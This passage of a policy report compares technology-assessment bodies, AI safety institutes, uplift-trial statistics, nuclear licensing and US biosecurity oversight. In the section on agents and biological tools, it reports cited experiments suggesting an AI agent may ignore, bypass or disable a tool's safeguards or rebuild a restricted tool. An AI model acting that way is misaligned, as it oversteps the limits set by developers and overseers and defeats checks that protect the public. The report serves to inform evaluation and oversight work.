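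GAO founded a larger unit, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, in 2019. It started with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140. The unit also publishes two-page explainers, including one on generative AI in June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A longer report followed a year later. In 2025 members of the House proposed cutting GAO's whole budget by about half, but Congress kept it roughly level for 2026.

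Graves and Schuman thought in 2020 that the unit had shown "significant competence". They favored giving it more independence and creating a smaller new office for emerging technologies alongside it. Blair, however, doubts that GAO has reproduced the old Office's peer review and access to expert staff and outside advisers.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, usually writes four-page briefings, which an MP can read before a vote. Many of the authors are doctoral students on three-month placements, who interview experts and send them drafts to check. A student could not have done the missile defence study in that time. The office had published more than 700 briefings by early 2024. Parliament made it permanent in 2001, and it has outlived the American office by three decades.

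Denmark's Board of Technology tried to address the complaint about the role of ordinary citizens by bringing together panels of about 15 of them, who questioned experts for several days and wrote their own conclusions. The Danish parliament ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board is now a private foundation.

### Assessing AI systems that change every few months

An 18-month assessment is too slow for some questions about AI. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, as in the British government's latest figures, it will grow during a study by a factor of 2^(months ÷ 5):

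| Time from request to publication | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 3 months, as for a short British briefing | 1.5 times |
| 9 months, as for the polygraph study | 3.5 times |
| 18 months, the Office's average | 12 times |
| 29 months, as for the public missile defence report | 56 times |

Even the short briefing would be somewhat out of date when it appeared, but only part of an assessment ages this fast. Carter's argument about burn times did not depend on which beam weapon engineers chose, and the polygraph arithmetic applies to any test for something rare. A company that screens millions of AI users for a few terrorists has the same problem with false accusations, whichever model it uses. An institute could study these lasting questions thoroughly, with a panel and outside review, and publish test results separately every few weeks.

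The Office's way of hiring would transfer well. An institute could keep a small core of people who know how to run an assessment and add specialists for each subject. A project that cost $500,000 in the mid-1990s would cost about $800,000 in 2019 prices and more today. The £1 million a year suggested earlier for first looks would therefore pay for roughly one full assessment a year, or many short ones.

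The governing board would be harder to copy. The Office served a legislature in which both parties wanted advice, whereas AI safety institutes belong to governments, and a minister has less reason to share control with opponents. Asking a board to approve every release would also delay urgent results. The board could instead approve the year's programme and the rules for publication, and leave individual findings to the staff. Even without a board, an institute could print a developer's objections beside its findings, as the Office did with those of the missile defence officials.

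An AI safety institute would also need better access to private information. The law required executive agencies to give the Office the information it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas, although it never did. Most evidence about AI belongs to companies, and the institutes usually have to rely on the companies' goodwill to see it.

An AI institute should not copy the ban on laboratories. When the Office found only four weak studies of polygraph screening, it could do little more than call for better research. An institute with its own testers can do some of that research itself, if it has tests that work on the technology.

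## Testing: what carries over to a new technology and what must be rebuilt

A full evaluation of a dangerous capability has six parts. Testers need access to the technology, a harm model that describes the steps by which someone could do damage with it, and a task that stands in for one or more of those steps. They also need a baseline, which is how well people do the task without the technology, and a threshold, which is the result that should prompt action. Finally, they must test whether the safeguards hold against someone determined to get around them.

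Suppose ministers ask an institute that has only ever tested chatbots to test a desktop machine that prints DNA.

| Part | What the institute could reuse | What it would have to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Contract terms on secrecy and publication | A laboratory where staff can run the machine safely |
| Harm model | The habit of listing an attacker's steps | The steps themselves |
| Task | Rules for marking results blind | A harmless stand-in for dangerous DNA |
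| Baseline | Random assignment of people to groups | Knowledge of how people get DNA today |
| Threshold | The practice of fixing it in advance | The number |
| Safeguards | The practice of attacking them | Knowledge of how the machine screens what people print |

Most of what carries over is experimental design, statistics and reporting, much of which AI researchers borrowed from other fields. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) takes its standards from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Four of its five principles come from a 2002 textbook framework for checking whether the numbers really show a difference, whether the tool caused it, whether the task measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether the result would hold for other people in other places. The fifth covers transparency and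 whether others can repeat and verify the work. All five apply just as well to testing a DNA printer.

The US institute's statistical guidance also carries over to new technologies. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends a family of statistical models that can separate the difficulty of the questions from the ability of the system answering them, and it warns evaluators not to confuse a system's score on one set of questions with its expected score on similar questions. If a system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, its score on those questions is exactly 80 per cent. As an estimate of how it would do on similar questions, that figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, because the 100 questions are only a sample.

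Some difficulties would disappear with the DNA machine, because it cannot memorise test questions. For AI models, NIST has asked researchers how to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions, and whether publishing a test spoils it for later use.

### Why the harm model needs specialists

A tool matters most at the step where attackers now fail, and an outsider may not know which step that is. Take an invented attack with three steps. A novice has an 80 per cent chance of making a sound plan, a 50 per cent chance of getting the materials and a 5 per cent chance of doing the laboratory work. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three is

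0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2%.

A tool that made planning certain would raise the overall chance of success to 2.5 per cent, while one that raised success in the laboratory from 5 to 20 per cent would raise it to 8 per cent. Testers who measured only planning would give the first tool a perfect score and might not notice the second. Someone who has watched beginners ruin cell cultures would be much less likely to leave laboratory work out of the test.

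*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring each stage separately: finding information, planning experiments, solving problems, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. It also recommends separate results for different users. A lone attacker may gain a lot of information and still lack the skill to use it, while an organised group can combine what it learns with people and equipment it already has.

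The threshold also depends on how severe the harm is. One extra success per hundred attempts would hardly matter for a tool that helps people forge parking permits, but it could be intolerable for one that helps them grow a pandemic virus. Compute thresholds don't help set this threshold, because they only determine which models deserve attention.

### The uplift study and its arithmetic

The uplift study probably needs the least rebuilding, because researchers can run one without knowing how the tool works. They randomly assign people to work with or without the tool and compare what they can do. The US institute's draft guidance on the method is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. The draft is about AI, but anyone who wants its design advice to work for other technologies can ask for that by then.

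Suppose 40 people use a new tool and 40 do without it. In the first group 14 succeed (35 per cent), and in the other 8 do (20 per cent). The difference is 15 points, with a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40) ≈ 9.8 points.

The 95 per cent interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 9.8, or about −4 to +34 percentage points. The tool might slightly reduce the success rate, or it might raise it from 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent.

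Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, which means that if the effect is real, the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 35 and 20 per cent, the study needs about 138 people per group, or 276 in total. With only 40 per group, the study would miss a real effect of this size about two times in three.

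The numbers get much worse when success is rare. Each row below shows a tool that doubles the success rate:

| Success without the tool | Success with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |

This is awkward for anyone testing for catastrophes, because the most dangerous tasks are usually ones that almost everybody fails.

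It also means that "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety. Suppose ministers would tolerate a rise of up to 10 percentage points. If the interval runs from −4 to +34, the true rise could be below or above that limit. Drug researchers handle this situation with non-inferiority trials, which try to show that any harm is smaller than a limit fixed beforehand. If 20 per cent of people succeed with or without the tool, ruling out a 10-point rise takes about 198 people per group, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly clearing a tool that is just at the limit. An institute could write this requirement into its rules now, for any technology, and let specialists set the limit.

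### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI's effect on novices' laboratory work. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, with 153 participants who had very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks, they could attend a four-hour session every weekday. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that biologists handle routinely standing in for a dangerous one. They received training only in safety and, before being randomly assigned to groups, in how to use AI.

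Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. Two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that assessors could not tell which group had produced each one.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

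The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps amateurs make viruses. The 95 per cent interval for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, so about 75 people per group seemed enough. With a baseline of 6.6 per cent, the formula above gives about 320 people per group to detect a doubling.

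Hong and colleagues got more out of the trial by recording partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got at least that far, and AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Recording steps as well as final results is good practice when testing any technology whose full misuse is too hard for most participants.

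The expensive parts of this trial would be of little use outside biology. They included a secure laboratory, five tasks with pass marks, and a stock of chemicals that included irrelevant ones so that participants had to choose. Even with experts involved, some pass marks were wrong. So few people passed the opening exercise in measuring liquids that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day. They also lowered the required virus yield after the study ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. The random assignment, the couriers and the preregistered analysis plan could be used in another field almost unchanged.

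### Comparing one study with another

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found that AI creates unusual problems for the method. A company may update a model halfway through a study. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the Massachusetts trial, and the organisers gave these models to the AI group. Participants in the control group may use AI at home, and hardly anyone now works without it, so it is hard to define "without the tool". One interviewee complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they would do after a few more years of practice.

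A DNA printer would avoid some of this, since testers can switch off its updates and lock the door. But small samples would remain a problem. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per group if split evenly, which is well short of the 138 in the example.

The tasks also vary so much that the headline numbers are hard to compare. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies since 2023, with findings that range from no significant uplift to novices answering 4.16 times as accurately with AI. The highest figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which 57 novices answered biology questions and did programming tasks on a computer, but did no lab work. This result is compatible with the Massachusetts trial, because AI may be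 far better at answering biology questions than at guiding a beginner through lab work, so it would be a mistake to average the two.

The choice of baseline can also hide a trend. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of a new model, Beam, compared it with an existing one, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with one model or the other. Nine of ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of ten using Kimi. A trial this small could detect only a very large difference, which the developer implicitly acknowledged by calling the result not statistically significant.

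Comparing a model with its rivals is a reasonable way to measure how much one more release adds to the danger, but it misses how the danger accumulates over many releases. If every new model makes an attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the model before it, each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten releases the chance of success has risen by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. An institute therefore needs to keep its own fixed baseline by testing people who use no AI, even though they are getting harder to recruit. The same would apply to successive generations of DNA printers.

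Shared methods would make test results easier to compare. According to NIST, the international network of institutes has published a list of key practices and open questions for measurement and evaluation. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Llama model in a 2024 pilot, they found that small differences in method could change the results. The US institute has also drafted rules for automated tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". That draft covers only language models, and much of it would presumably need rewriting for a technology that doesn't answer questions.

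### How nuclear regulators generalised their rules

American nuclear regulators have tried to turn safety rules for one technology into rules for a whole family of technologies. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. The main American licensing rules, Part 50, date from 1956, and regulators built them around that design. A second set, Part 52, followed in 1989.

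Some of the requirements make no sense for other reactors. One caps the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius) during an accident, but some molten-salt reactors dissolve their fuel in the coolant and have no tubes. A company with such a design had to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for an exemption from each rule that didn't fit, and then show that its reactor was safe in some other way.

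In January 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027. The NRC published a proposal in October 2024 and issued the final rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026. This was well before the deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026) but more than seven years after Congress's order. The rule applies to a wide range of fission reactors, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*.

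Part 53 relies less on specified equipment and more on results. Applicants analyse what could go wrong with their design, how likely it is and how much radiation might reach people. They then show that the plant would meet the safety standards. Security requirements also vary with the risk. The rule is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Parts 50 and 52 remain available. A company with a conventional reactor can keep using the familiar rules.

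Supporters of nuclear power liked most of this but worried about how it would work. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* praises the final rule for making it easier to build the same design at several sites, but notes that much depends on how consistently the NRC treats earlier applications. Under a general rule, officials usually write fewer requirements in advance and make more judgements case by case, so applicants have to guess what the officials will accept.

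Critics concerned about safety have a more basic objection, that risk analysis works best with decades of operating records, which new designs do not have. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in 2021 that regulators should consider requiring full-size prototypes of such reactors before licensing them for commercial use. Others raised the principle that plants should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, not merely below the legal limit. According to Campbell's *Navigating Nuclear*, the NRC replied that referring to its existing radiation standards was sufficient.

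It is too early to know whether Part 53 makes licensing faster or reactors safer. The NRC (2026) published nine guidance documents with the rule, promised more guidance, and expected to issue several further licensing rules within months under a presidential order. The old rules had not completely blocked new designs. In December 2023 the NRC used Part 50 to approve construction of Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt.

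The nuclear case gives limited support for general tests. The NRC could write one framework because all fission reactors threaten people in much the same way, and that threat has a single measure, radiation dose. A chatbot that finds software flaws and a machine that prints DNA share no such measure. An institute could probably write one framework for tools that help people make biological weapons and another for tools that help them break into computers. A single framework for both would have to be as general as "state your harm model and fix your threshold in advance", which is useful advice but a weak test.

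### Two harmless results and a dangerous combination

Testers usually examine one product at a time, but products that look harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. The clearest current example is an AI agent that operates biological tools, such as software that designs proteins or predicts the effects of a genetic change. Many of these tools are hard to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop leading AI models, lists the tasks a user must handle: choosing the right tool, typing commands, preparing the data, writing scripts and interpreting technical output. An agent can increasingly do all of these.

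Suppose testers divide novices into four groups and find these success rates on a design task:

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Without the biological tool | 5% | 10% |
| With the biological tool | 8% | 40% |

Testing only the agent would show a gain of 5 points, and testing only the tool would show a gain of 3. A person with both gains 35 points, which is 27 more than the two separate gains combined. The extra gain comes from the combination, because the tool provides the ability to design and the agent provides the ability to use the tool.

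Measuring this takes many participants. Even with 160, 40 in each group, the 95 per cent interval for those 27 points runs from about 6 to 48. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Five agents and ten tools make 50 pairs, but there are 225 combinations of one agent and two tools.

The practical answer is to let agents attempt the tasks without human participants and keep human trials for the worst combinations. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents this way on tasks that need both biology and programming, and leading models already match or exceed human experts on it. In a real laboratory check, o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote and ran instructions that made a robot assemble DNA successfully. Typed questions could have shown that the model knew how DNA assembly works, but not that it could get a robot to do it.

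Safeguards also need testing in combination. A tool's developer might block certain uses and show that ordinary users cannot get round the block. But the Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that such barriers are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. An agent might also rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and free software. Testers could then misjudge the risk even if they were right to approve the tool's safeguards.

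The Forum suggests that some AI developers are well placed to run these evaluations, and they do have the best access to their own agents. But each company has the most reason to test its own products, and the most dangerous combination may be one company's agent and a university's free software. A public institute could compare agents from several companies on the same set of tools, if its agreements allowed it to connect the models to other people's software.

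### Getting access, by consent or otherwise

The American institute gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that staff can measure a model's capabilities separately from how well its safeguards work. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

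The institute needs no agreement to test models with published weights. It has assessed several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But it gets access to such models too late to influence their release.

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could also compel AI companies to act. A presidential order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict which technologies may go abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*,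 published that October, described the outcome as licensing in practice.

That description seems fair, because a company that has just watched officials take a rival's best products off the market will think hard before refusing a voluntary test. Still, export controls are a poor substitute for a right of access. They let officials decide who may receive a technology, but they don't give testers a method, a pass mark or a duty to publish reasons. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on how the framework worked, so a developer could not easily learn what would satisfy it.

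Officials could copy arrangements used for other technologies. For example, American companies must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before they start making a new chemical. This rule covers even chemicals that nobody has thought of yet. But giving notice costs companies much less than testing, and the law doesn't generally require them to run safety tests first, so officials often have to estimate a new chemical's danger from similar chemicals.

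The closest parallel to the AI agreements is probably the consultation that the US Food and Drug Administration has offered developers of genetically modified crops since the 1990s. It is voluntary, and developers have routinely used it before selling food from a new plant. But they submit a summary of their own safety data, and the agency does not normally test the plant.

No comparable scheme seems to give government testers an early look at a DNA printer. American export controls cover some of the more capable machines, but a licence to ship one abroad is not a safety test. Testers could buy a machine that is already on sale. They would not need anyone's permission to test a technique published in a journal, but they would need a secure enough laboratory and staff with enough experience of dangerous organisms to know when to stop.

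## Sharing the work with specialist bodies: the biosecurity record

Health agencies and defence laboratories already employ people with that experience. An AI safety institute can borrow them instead of hiring its own, provided the government has settled who does what. The United States has divided up this kind of work in biology for half a century. In 2019 its National Institutes of Health (NIH) also ran something close to an experiment on remits when it replaced a committee for one technology with one for any emerging biotechnology.

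### The committee for recombinant DNA

NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974, when gene splicing was new and nobody knew how dangerous it might be. The committee drafted guidelines that sorted experiments by risk and set precautions for each category, and NIH published them in 1976. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), each research institution also had to create its own committee to review risks and check its safety measures. That left the RAC freer to concentrate on unfamiliar work.

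The guidelines never became regulations, so NIH enforced them through its grants. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow them in all such research, including projects that NIH did not fund. In 1980 it emerged that an American researcher had tried to transfer genes into patients in Italy and Israel to avoid the committee, and the researcher lost access to NIH funding.

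RAC prepared for gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, before anyone had a trial to propose. In 1985 one of its subcommittees, chaired by an ethicist, drafted more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer. The committee approved its first trial in 1988. A specialist body can evidently prepare for new developments, at least those that grow out of technology it already knows.

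The caseload then grew quickly. Two trials from 2013 were numbered 1230 and 1231. If the numbers run in order from 1988, researchers had submitted about 50 trials a year. RAC debated only some of these in public. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) puts the share as low as 20 per cent, which would be about ten trials a year. RAC typically chose trials like one that planned to inject a virus carrying a working gene into the spinal fluid of children with a rare and fatal nerve disease. Nobody had given patients that gene or used that route before.

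As gene therapy became more familiar, RAC lost its powers. In 1995 NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, agreed that the FDA would take the lead in regulating trials. A year later NIH proposed abolishing RAC, arguing that the committee had always given up oversight as parts of the field matured. Members of the public objected, so NIH kept RAC as an adviser but ended its role in approving trials. Researchers at NIH-funded institutions still had to submit their plans.

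In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager with an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial. Investigators found conflicts of interest, as well as faults in how researchers had reported serious harm to patients and in how the FDA had shared information with NIH and RAC. Two expert bodies had been responsible for the same field, but the information had not reached everyone who needed it. NIH and the FDA responded by coordinating their reporting rules and creating a common database.

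### Its successor for all emerging biotechnology

By 2013 the Institute of Medicine, an expert body that advised the government on health, thought RAC should review individual trials only in exceptional cases. According to Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013), it also suggested that NIH consider a similar process for human research in any field that uses emerging technologies. Grens, in *Ease Gene Therapy Reviews*, summed up the advice as putting the committee's resources to better use on technologies that people understood far less.

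The Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which NIH created in 2019, had that breadth but not the caseload.

| | RAC | NExTRAC |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Recombinant DNA, including gene therapy | Any emerging biotechnology |
| Where its work came from | Trials that researchers had to submit | Questions from NIH |
| Powers | Approved trials until the 1990s, then gave advice | Gave advice to the director of NIH |
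| Meetings | Four a year in 2013 | About two a year |
| Main output | Guidelines, reviews of trials, tracking of harm to patients | Four reports |

NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* lists the committee's four reports. The first, in December 2020, set out a framework for choosing and discussing subjects. The second, in September 2021, covered gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows. A report on data science followed in September 2023, and one on involving the public in clinical research in November 2025.

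NIH had asked the group working on the framework to find good ways to spot biotechnologies that might raise scientific, safety or ethical problems. It told the group to focus on developments that could reasonably be anticipated rather than hypothetical ones. This kept the scanning manageable but, like Lutnick's instruction to study "demonstrable" risks, directed attention away from technologies that nobody has yet specified.

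The committee's end was confusing. Members learned in May 2025 that it would close, according to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026), a critical report for the campaign group Public Citizen, dates the termination to June and cites a federal database that lists cost-cutting as the reason. In September, NIH announced in *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) that the director was re-establishing the committee because its activities were in the public interest. A federal advisory committee needs a charter to meet, so NIH presumably revived this one to let it finish its last report.

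The committee met for the last time on 29 September, in a two-hour online meeting, although its new charter could have lasted until September 2027. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) set aside 25 minutes for a welcome and recognition of the committee's accomplishments, and most of the rest for the report on public involvement. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told members that closing the committee "does not represent a diminished commitment by me to seek advice".

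### How much the wide remit explains

NExTRAC's output looks poor beside RAC's, but NIH changed more than the remit in 2019. The new committee also had no trials to review and no say over which topics it studied.

It had very little money as well. Its 2025 charter put the yearly cost at $208,490 for the committee and $212,369 for staff support, which paid for less than one full-time person. If NIH spent that much every year for six years, each report cost

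6 × ($208,490 + $212,369) ÷ 4 ≈ $631,000.

The Office of Technology Assessment spent about $800,000 per project in 2019 prices, so NExTRAC was not obviously wasteful. The comparison is rough because the Office's studies were probably more thorough and NExTRAC's budget may have varied. Still, a committee with 0.8 of a staff member would have published few reports on any subject.

A wide remit lets the parent agency fill the agenda with whatever it finds useful at the time, and this probably did some harm at NExTRAC. The committee could address only the areas on which NIH requested advice, and for its last two years NIH had it working on public involvement in clinical research, which is not a technology. NIH could hardly have given that job to a committee for recombinant DNA.

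It may also have left the committee with fewer defenders. When NIH tried to abolish RAC in 1996, people could name trials that would lose public review. No researcher was waiting for a decision from NExTRAC in 2025, so closing it caused no visible disruption.

But NExTRAC's wide remit is a weak explanation for its closure. The government ended 75 health department committees that year, including NExTRAC, and many of the others had narrow subjects. RAC had nearly closed three decades earlier because its single subject had become too familiar, a danger that a committee for emerging technologies in general would not face. This history is evidence against giving a wide remit to a body without cases, staff or control of its agenda, but it is much weaker evidence against giving one to a body that has all three.

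### The specialist bodies and the gaps between them

The Federal Select Agent Program is the strongest part of the American system. The departments of health and agriculture keep a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins, and anyone who holds or transfers one must follow their rules. According to GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), officials enforce these rules through reports, inspections and checks on stocks, with legal penalties for violations.

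The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on how to oversee research that people could misuse, is in worse shape. Unlike NExTRAC, it is required by law, but it has still been neglected. In July 2014, during a series of accidents in federal laboratories, officials dismissed 11 of its 23 members by email, and two of them told Begley and Morgan (2014) that they had received no warning. NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* lists no meetings between May 2017 and January 2020, and none since November 2024. The page shows five voting members out of a possible 25, and a charter that was due to expire in April 2026 unless the government renewed it.

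The board's most recent task was to work out how to limit the risks of AI models that could help design a dangerous organism. It was supposed to consider tests of such models and draw on guidance from the US institute. Although the board had a narrow remit and a legal mandate, NIH lists no report from it on this subject.

Several other rules cover laboratories, but most depend on federal money. The Congressional Research Service found in July 2026 that, apart from the rules for select agents, no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties. Legis1 (2026), a news service that covers Congress, described the result as a patchwork of guidance and self-governance. The White House has since filled some of the gaps with the July ban on funding dangerous research and a 5 November policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. But the Congressional Research Service's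 *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) repeated the finding on 16 November.

A hypothetical private company has found a cheap way to build viruses from scratch. It takes no federal money and has so far built only a mild virus that appears on no official list.

| Body or rule | What it covers | Would it apply to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Listed germs and toxins, whoever holds them | No, because the virus is not on the list |
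| NIH guidelines | Recombinant and synthetic DNA research at institutions that receive NIH money for it | No |
| July 2026 research policy | Federally funded research | No |
| November 2026 screening policy | Synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines that recipients of federal life sciences funding buy | No |
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Advice on oversight of biomedical research | It could discuss the method if officials asked |
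| Government biosafety manual | Good practice in any biological laboratory | Only as advice |

The company would come under federal control as soon as it built a listed virus, but by then its method might be widely known. Private laboratories have escaped notice before. In Reedley, California, officials discovered only by luck that an illegal company was storing human pathogens without proper precautions.

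The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, blames such gaps on a "streetlight effect", in which each agency looks for dangers where its own powers apply. Export control officials, for example, look for things they can stop at the border. A biologist who uses no listed germ may assume the work raises no security concerns.

The patchwork also duplicates work. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* describes inspectors from several agencies visiting the same laboratory on different schedules to ask the same questions. The commission, which Congress created to advise it, found that many of these agencies treat biosecurity as a side issue. They took 13 years to update their guidance on screening DNA orders and 10 to revise the rules for research that people could misuse.

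### Proposals for a single agency

Several groups have concluded that the United States should give most of this work to one body. The most detailed plan, from October 2024, proposes a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. The agency would take over the select agent rules, oversight of research that people could misuse, screening of DNA orders, import permits and the welfare of laboratory animals. It would inspect private laboratories as well as public ones, keep a national register of those that handle the most dangerous germs, and assess new technologies. Environmental regulators would keep control of modified microbes released outdoors.

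The commission proposed something similar in April 2025. Its new body would start by modernising the select agent rules and enforcing DNA screening, then take on other policies over time. It would also test laboratory equipment itself, pay for research into better safeguards, and let scientists report problems without being blamed. This body would be much better at finding things out than the Office of Technology Assessment, which had no laboratories, or NExTRAC, which had no investigators.

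Supporters of a new agency disagree about where to put it. The commission prefers the Department of Commerce, partly because of the department's "culture of promoting innovation". But the Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) argues that the agency must be separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes research in the life sciences. The commission cites this proposal in support of its own, although putting the agency in a department that promotes innovation seems to conflict with the separation the Bush School calls for.

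The Bush School's argument is stronger for a body with power over laboratories. NIH funded much of the research that RAC reviewed, and it later decided what NExTRAC could discuss and when it should close. The commission's choice is easier to defend for a body that only tests and advises, because companies may cooperate more readily with a department that wants them to succeed.

Congress has moved more cautiously. According to the Federation, Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a 2026 bill, would make the White House identify gaps, look for responsibilities it could combine, and write a plan. It would not create an agency. The Federation wants any resulting body to meet seven requirements. The most useful for unfamiliar technologies is that officials should identify a concern before they choose a tool to deal with it, and should keep the two decisions independent.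 They should also be able to create new tools, test them on a small scale and revise them regularly, as engineers do with software.

The Federation says that an agency of this kind would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months instead of two decades. This is a guess, since no such agency has ever existed, and new agencies can also be slow.

A rival bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would do much less. It would create a board to review federal funding for high-risk research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Like RAC, the board would decide real cases, but the company in the example would not have to go before it.

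### The case against merging

The government could keep the existing bodies and ask each to improve. In December 2024 two departments published a plan to do this, with recommendations for each agency to carry out on its own. The commission rejects this approach because it does not address the fragmentation, and the record of slow updates supports that judgement.

But a merger has drawbacks that its supporters tend to treat as temporary. Congress would have to transfer legal powers, staff and budgets from several departments, and experienced people might leave. Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and two decades later auditors still listed parts of its management among the government's high-risk areas.

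A single agency is also easier to disable than several. The Select Agent Program kept inspecting laboratories when the advisory board stopped meeting. If both had belonged to one agency, a hostile minister or a budget cut could have weakened them together.

Whether several bodies notice more than one does depends on how often they miss the same things. Suppose that 70 per cent of new biological dangers fall within the remits of two specialist bodies, and the other 30 per cent within nobody's. Each specialist body notices 60 per cent of the dangers in its remit. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them notices

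1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%

of the dangers they share, or 59 per cent of all dangers. Suppose a single agency would notice 65 per cent of everything, and that a small extra body assigned only to the gaps would notice 40 per cent of what lies there.

| Arrangement | Noticed if mistakes are independent | Noticed if both specialists miss the same dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialist bodies | 59% | 42% |
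| Two specialist bodies and one for the gaps | 71% | 54% |
| A single agency | 65% | 65% |

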